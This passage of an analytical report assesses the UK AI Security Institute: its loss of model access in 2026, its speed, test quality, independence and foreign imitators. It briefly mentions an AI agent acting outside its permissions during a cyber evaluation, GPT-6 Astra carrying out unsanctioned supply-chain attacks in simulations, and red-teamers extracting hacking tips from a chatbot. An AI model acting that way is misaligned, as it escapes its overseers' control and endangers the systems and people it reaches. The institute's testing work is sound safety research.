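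The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the reversal followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described a request, as Politico had. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

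The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 when it launched, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and a pre-release test would have begun even earlier. The date when testers could actually use the withheld models is not public.

Faster hiring or buying would have made no difference. Britain controlled AISI's researchers, contracts and computers, but the models were on the servers of companies that answer to American law. AISI had only a voluntary promise to rely on, while the companies had a recent reason to take the White House seriously. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users.

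A British law compelling access would have been at best a partial remedy. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so there was no British sale to block. A company given conflicting orders by two governments would also probably obey its own. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. The amendments Narayan was preparing in October dealt with a separate problem and would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches.

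AISI can still test a model once it is on general sale, as any customer could, but by then it is too late to influence the release. It cannot test models like Mythos 5.1 this way, because only approved partners can use them. For access to those, it depends on ministers to make its case in Washington, and the White House can still make the same request about the next model.

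## How the design has been judged and copied

In autumn 2026 ministers thought AISI's access to models was worth lobbying the White House for. It is harder to judge how well the unit's design works, partly because much of the praise comes from the government that runs it. A fair test would cover how quickly the unit got going, how good its technical work is, whether companies and ministers act on its findings, how independent it is, and whether it can outlast its founders.

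### Speed

Sunak secured a promise of access for the Taskforce in May 2023, but the American institute did not sign its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, according to TIME. Turning the British promise into tests took longer, and shortly before the 2024 general election the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

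AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, and DSIT put the total at more than 30 in its annual report for 2025–26. Both figures come from the government, and neither separates long examinations before release from short tests of products already on sale.

The best example of AISI's speed is its test of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, though the test may have taken longer, since AISI could have had the model before then.

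Even so, a ministry without its own testers would have struggled to match this speed. Getting from bids to a contract took 12 days through DSIT's list of pre-approved suppliers, one of its faster ways to buy outside help. Speed is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping researchers on the payroll.

### Technical quality

Security experts widely cited the Mythos findings, according to The New York Times. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

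The take-up of Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, provides broader evidence. AISI made it open source in May 2024, as *Our fourth progress report* announced, so anyone can use it for free. TIME reported that by January 2025 it was popular with businesses and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that several other national institutes and independent evaluators used it, including some in the United States. None of them had to, and specialists are unlikely to build their work on a bad tool. Inspect's popularity is therefore evidence of good engineering, but a tester can run sound software and still misjudge how dangerous a model is.

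AISI's own testing has also gone wrong at least once. The institute published an incident report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" during one of its cyber evaluations, meaning that an AI system acted outside its permissions. On 1 October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations and admitted that work remained. Testing dangerous abilities can create some of the risk the institute is meant to measure, so a government copying it would need to pay for secure test environments as well as researchers.

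### Influence on companies

TIME concluded in January 2025 that AISI had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The New York Times similarly found in May 2026 that AISI published some research but shared much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

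Security is a good reason to withhold a method of getting round a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to withhold simple totals. AISI could publish how many serious flaws it reported in a year, and how many the companies fixed before release, without helping an attacker.

The limited evidence suggests that companies fix some of the problems AISI finds. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's red teams, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also spoke of finding and fixing vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely. Both men speak for the government, but the companies have supported part of the claim. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says that in autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported working with AISI and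 its American counterpart to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Their source for the vulnerabilities is DSIT's annual report, so they are repeating the government's claim.

AISI told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. That speaks well of the testers, but it also means that after three years of testing they could still break every leading model they tested, although newer ones may take more effort. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Publishing such times for each model would show whether safeguards were improving.

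### Influence on ministers

The clearest sign of influence on ministers is the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In the first passage, AISI's directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). In the second, they concluded, again warning of uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

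AISI had also estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). On 30 November, the day the letter became public, the institute published its *Technical primer*, which explains the subject to readers outside government.

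Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on keeping humans in control. He also gave AISI the new task of publishing details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The letter was only one reason for this. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI wrote it, and he told MPs that his position also came from conversations with other leaders. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he cited a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. The letter arrived one day before a planned statement, so it probably supported a decision he had largely made. Still, he made his case partly in AISI's words, and few research units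 can get a warning to Parliament overnight.

### Independence

AISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, so it needs to stay on good terms with them. Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve these relationships and that they were hard to avoid in a voluntary system. TIME suggested that, in one light, AISI could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies releasing potentially dangerous systems. Ian Hogarth replied that AI safety work was a global public good and that no company or country could do it alone. His reply is a fair defence of the work, but it does not address AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill.

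At least one publication suggests that AISI is willing to embarrass a company it relies on. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.) The report came four days after Politico revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back new models. Because AISI chooses which findings to publish, this example cannot show whether it has withheld others.

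Ministers have been reluctant to replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, Narayan told MPs that the government had worked with the companies and Washington to retain access, and that AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He did not propose a legal right to access.

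In a speech on the same day, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because the state could not enforce its existing laws on child labour. The comparison supports hiring experts, but AISI, unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

An earlier plan would have changed AISI's position more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes media reports that DSIT wanted a bill to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn what was then the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Neither change had happened by November 2026. Arm's-length status would have put some distance between AISI and ministers, but only binding commitments would have made it less dependent on the companies.

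Some of the politicians and advisers behind the Taskforce have since taken roles at Anthropic, a company it was meant to examine. Sunak became a senior adviser. The official committee that reviewed his appointment agreed in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as Prime Minister. Matt Clifford, the Taskforce's first vice-chair, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

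Neither man runs AISI, and Anthropic still left it out of the Mythos 5.1 tests. But the moves make it harder for AISI to convince the public that it is independent of the industry.

AISI also has to answer to Parliament, and it was slow to do so. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee covering business and science, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 to complain that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete had taken over only in August, after the request arrived. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists him as a witness five weeks after the complaint, alongside the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary.

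### Survival after the founders

AISI kept working after it lost its chief scientist and chief technology officer in 2026. The GPT-6 Astra results, the tests of Gemini 4 Argon and the letter to Burnham all came after Irving left. Both main parties also support it. Burnham, a Labour Prime Minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with establishing what he called "a global asset". His government's Budget allocated another £500 million to a group of programmes that includes frontier AI testing, although the announcement did not specify AISI's share.

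The founders have not really left, though. Hogarth and Leung are still chair and vice-chair, and when AISI needed new leaders in 2026, it turned to de Zoete and Burnikell, who had been involved at the start. That was sensible, but it means nobody yet knows how the design would work under a director who has no history with the unit and no personal connection to Downing Street.

### No evaluation of the design itself

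Several outsiders have examined what AISI does, but no published evaluation appears to test how it is organised. The fullest official assessment is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which Byrne cited when he questioned Burnham. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" and said it depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which the government should protect and strengthen. They warned that cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

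The committee then listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or stop a release. All ten concern the rules for AI developers rather than AISI's recruitment exceptions, pay or place inside a ministry, so the MPs endorsed the aim of hiring talented people without judging how AISI does it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise concentrate on AISI's mission. They want it to help build a British AI-testing industry and to do more research on problems such as verifying what AI agents have done. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

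The National Audit Office, which examines whether public spending gives value for money, would be the natural body to compare the design with its alternatives. It recently reported on DSIT's investment in research infrastructure, but its *Science and innovation* page lists no published or ongoing study of AISI.

A useful study would compare AISI with other ways of doing the same work, such as an arm's-length body or long contracts with non-profit testers. It would need figures that AISI has not published, including how long it takes to fill a job using class approvals and how many researchers leave before their contracts end. Without those figures, people who agree that AISI works well can still reasonably disagree about whether its unusual hiring and pay are the reason.

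### What other British bodies have copied

AISI's hiring method has spread to other organisations. The Civil Service Commission wrote in January 2026 that it had extended class approvals to them after the pilot with AISI, but it did not name them or say how many people they had hired. The approvals cover how a department appoints people, not what it pays them, so this does not show that anyone has copied AISI's pay.

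No 10 Data Science, the Downing Street team, resembles the Taskforce but cannot be a copy of it, because it already existed when it helped the Taskforce with computing in 2023. If anything, the Taskforce learned from it.

The AI Taskforce of 2026 is more like the 2023 taskforce, as it also reports directly to the Prime Minister and has a prominent chair. But the government took that arrangement from the Vaccine Taskforce both times, so the two bodies may be similar because they share a model. The new body does not test models, and Narayan did not mention special hiring or pay in the October statement to MPs.

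### What other countries have copied

The government has claimed a great deal of influence abroad. Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords in March 2026 that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with AISI-like organisations, many of which had British help. Their source is a government announcement about an international network of institutes, and a country can join a network without having any staff who can test a frontier model.

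The United States is the most useful comparison because its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work. It belongs to the Commerce Department and has tested models jointly with AISI. According to TIME, the two institutes were founded at the same time, so the American one was more a parallel effort than a copy. The New York Times reports that it will receive about $10 million in 2026, compared with £360 million for AISI, but the British figure almost certainly covers several years. AISI's reported £66 million a year is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, or nearly nine times the American budget.

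Money has not given AISI better access to models. During the interruption of autumn 2026, American organisations could test Mythos 5.1 and AISI could not. A government with AI companies in its own country may get further with a small team than Britain can with a large one, while other countries could copy AISI's budget and hiring rules in full and still have no models to test before release.

British influence is easier to trace in Australia. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others. The newspaper did not report the Australian centre's budget, staff numbers or any special hiring powers. The visit is good evidence that Australia took advice from AISI, but it does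 not show that Australian officials can hire researchers without open competition or pay them well above the normal scale, which are the hardest parts of the design to copy.

Other governments may soon have less reason to build their own units. On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered them AISI's expertise to help check the safety of frontier models. A small country might reasonably accept, although it would then rely on Britain for its tests. Britain in turn relies on American companies for the models.
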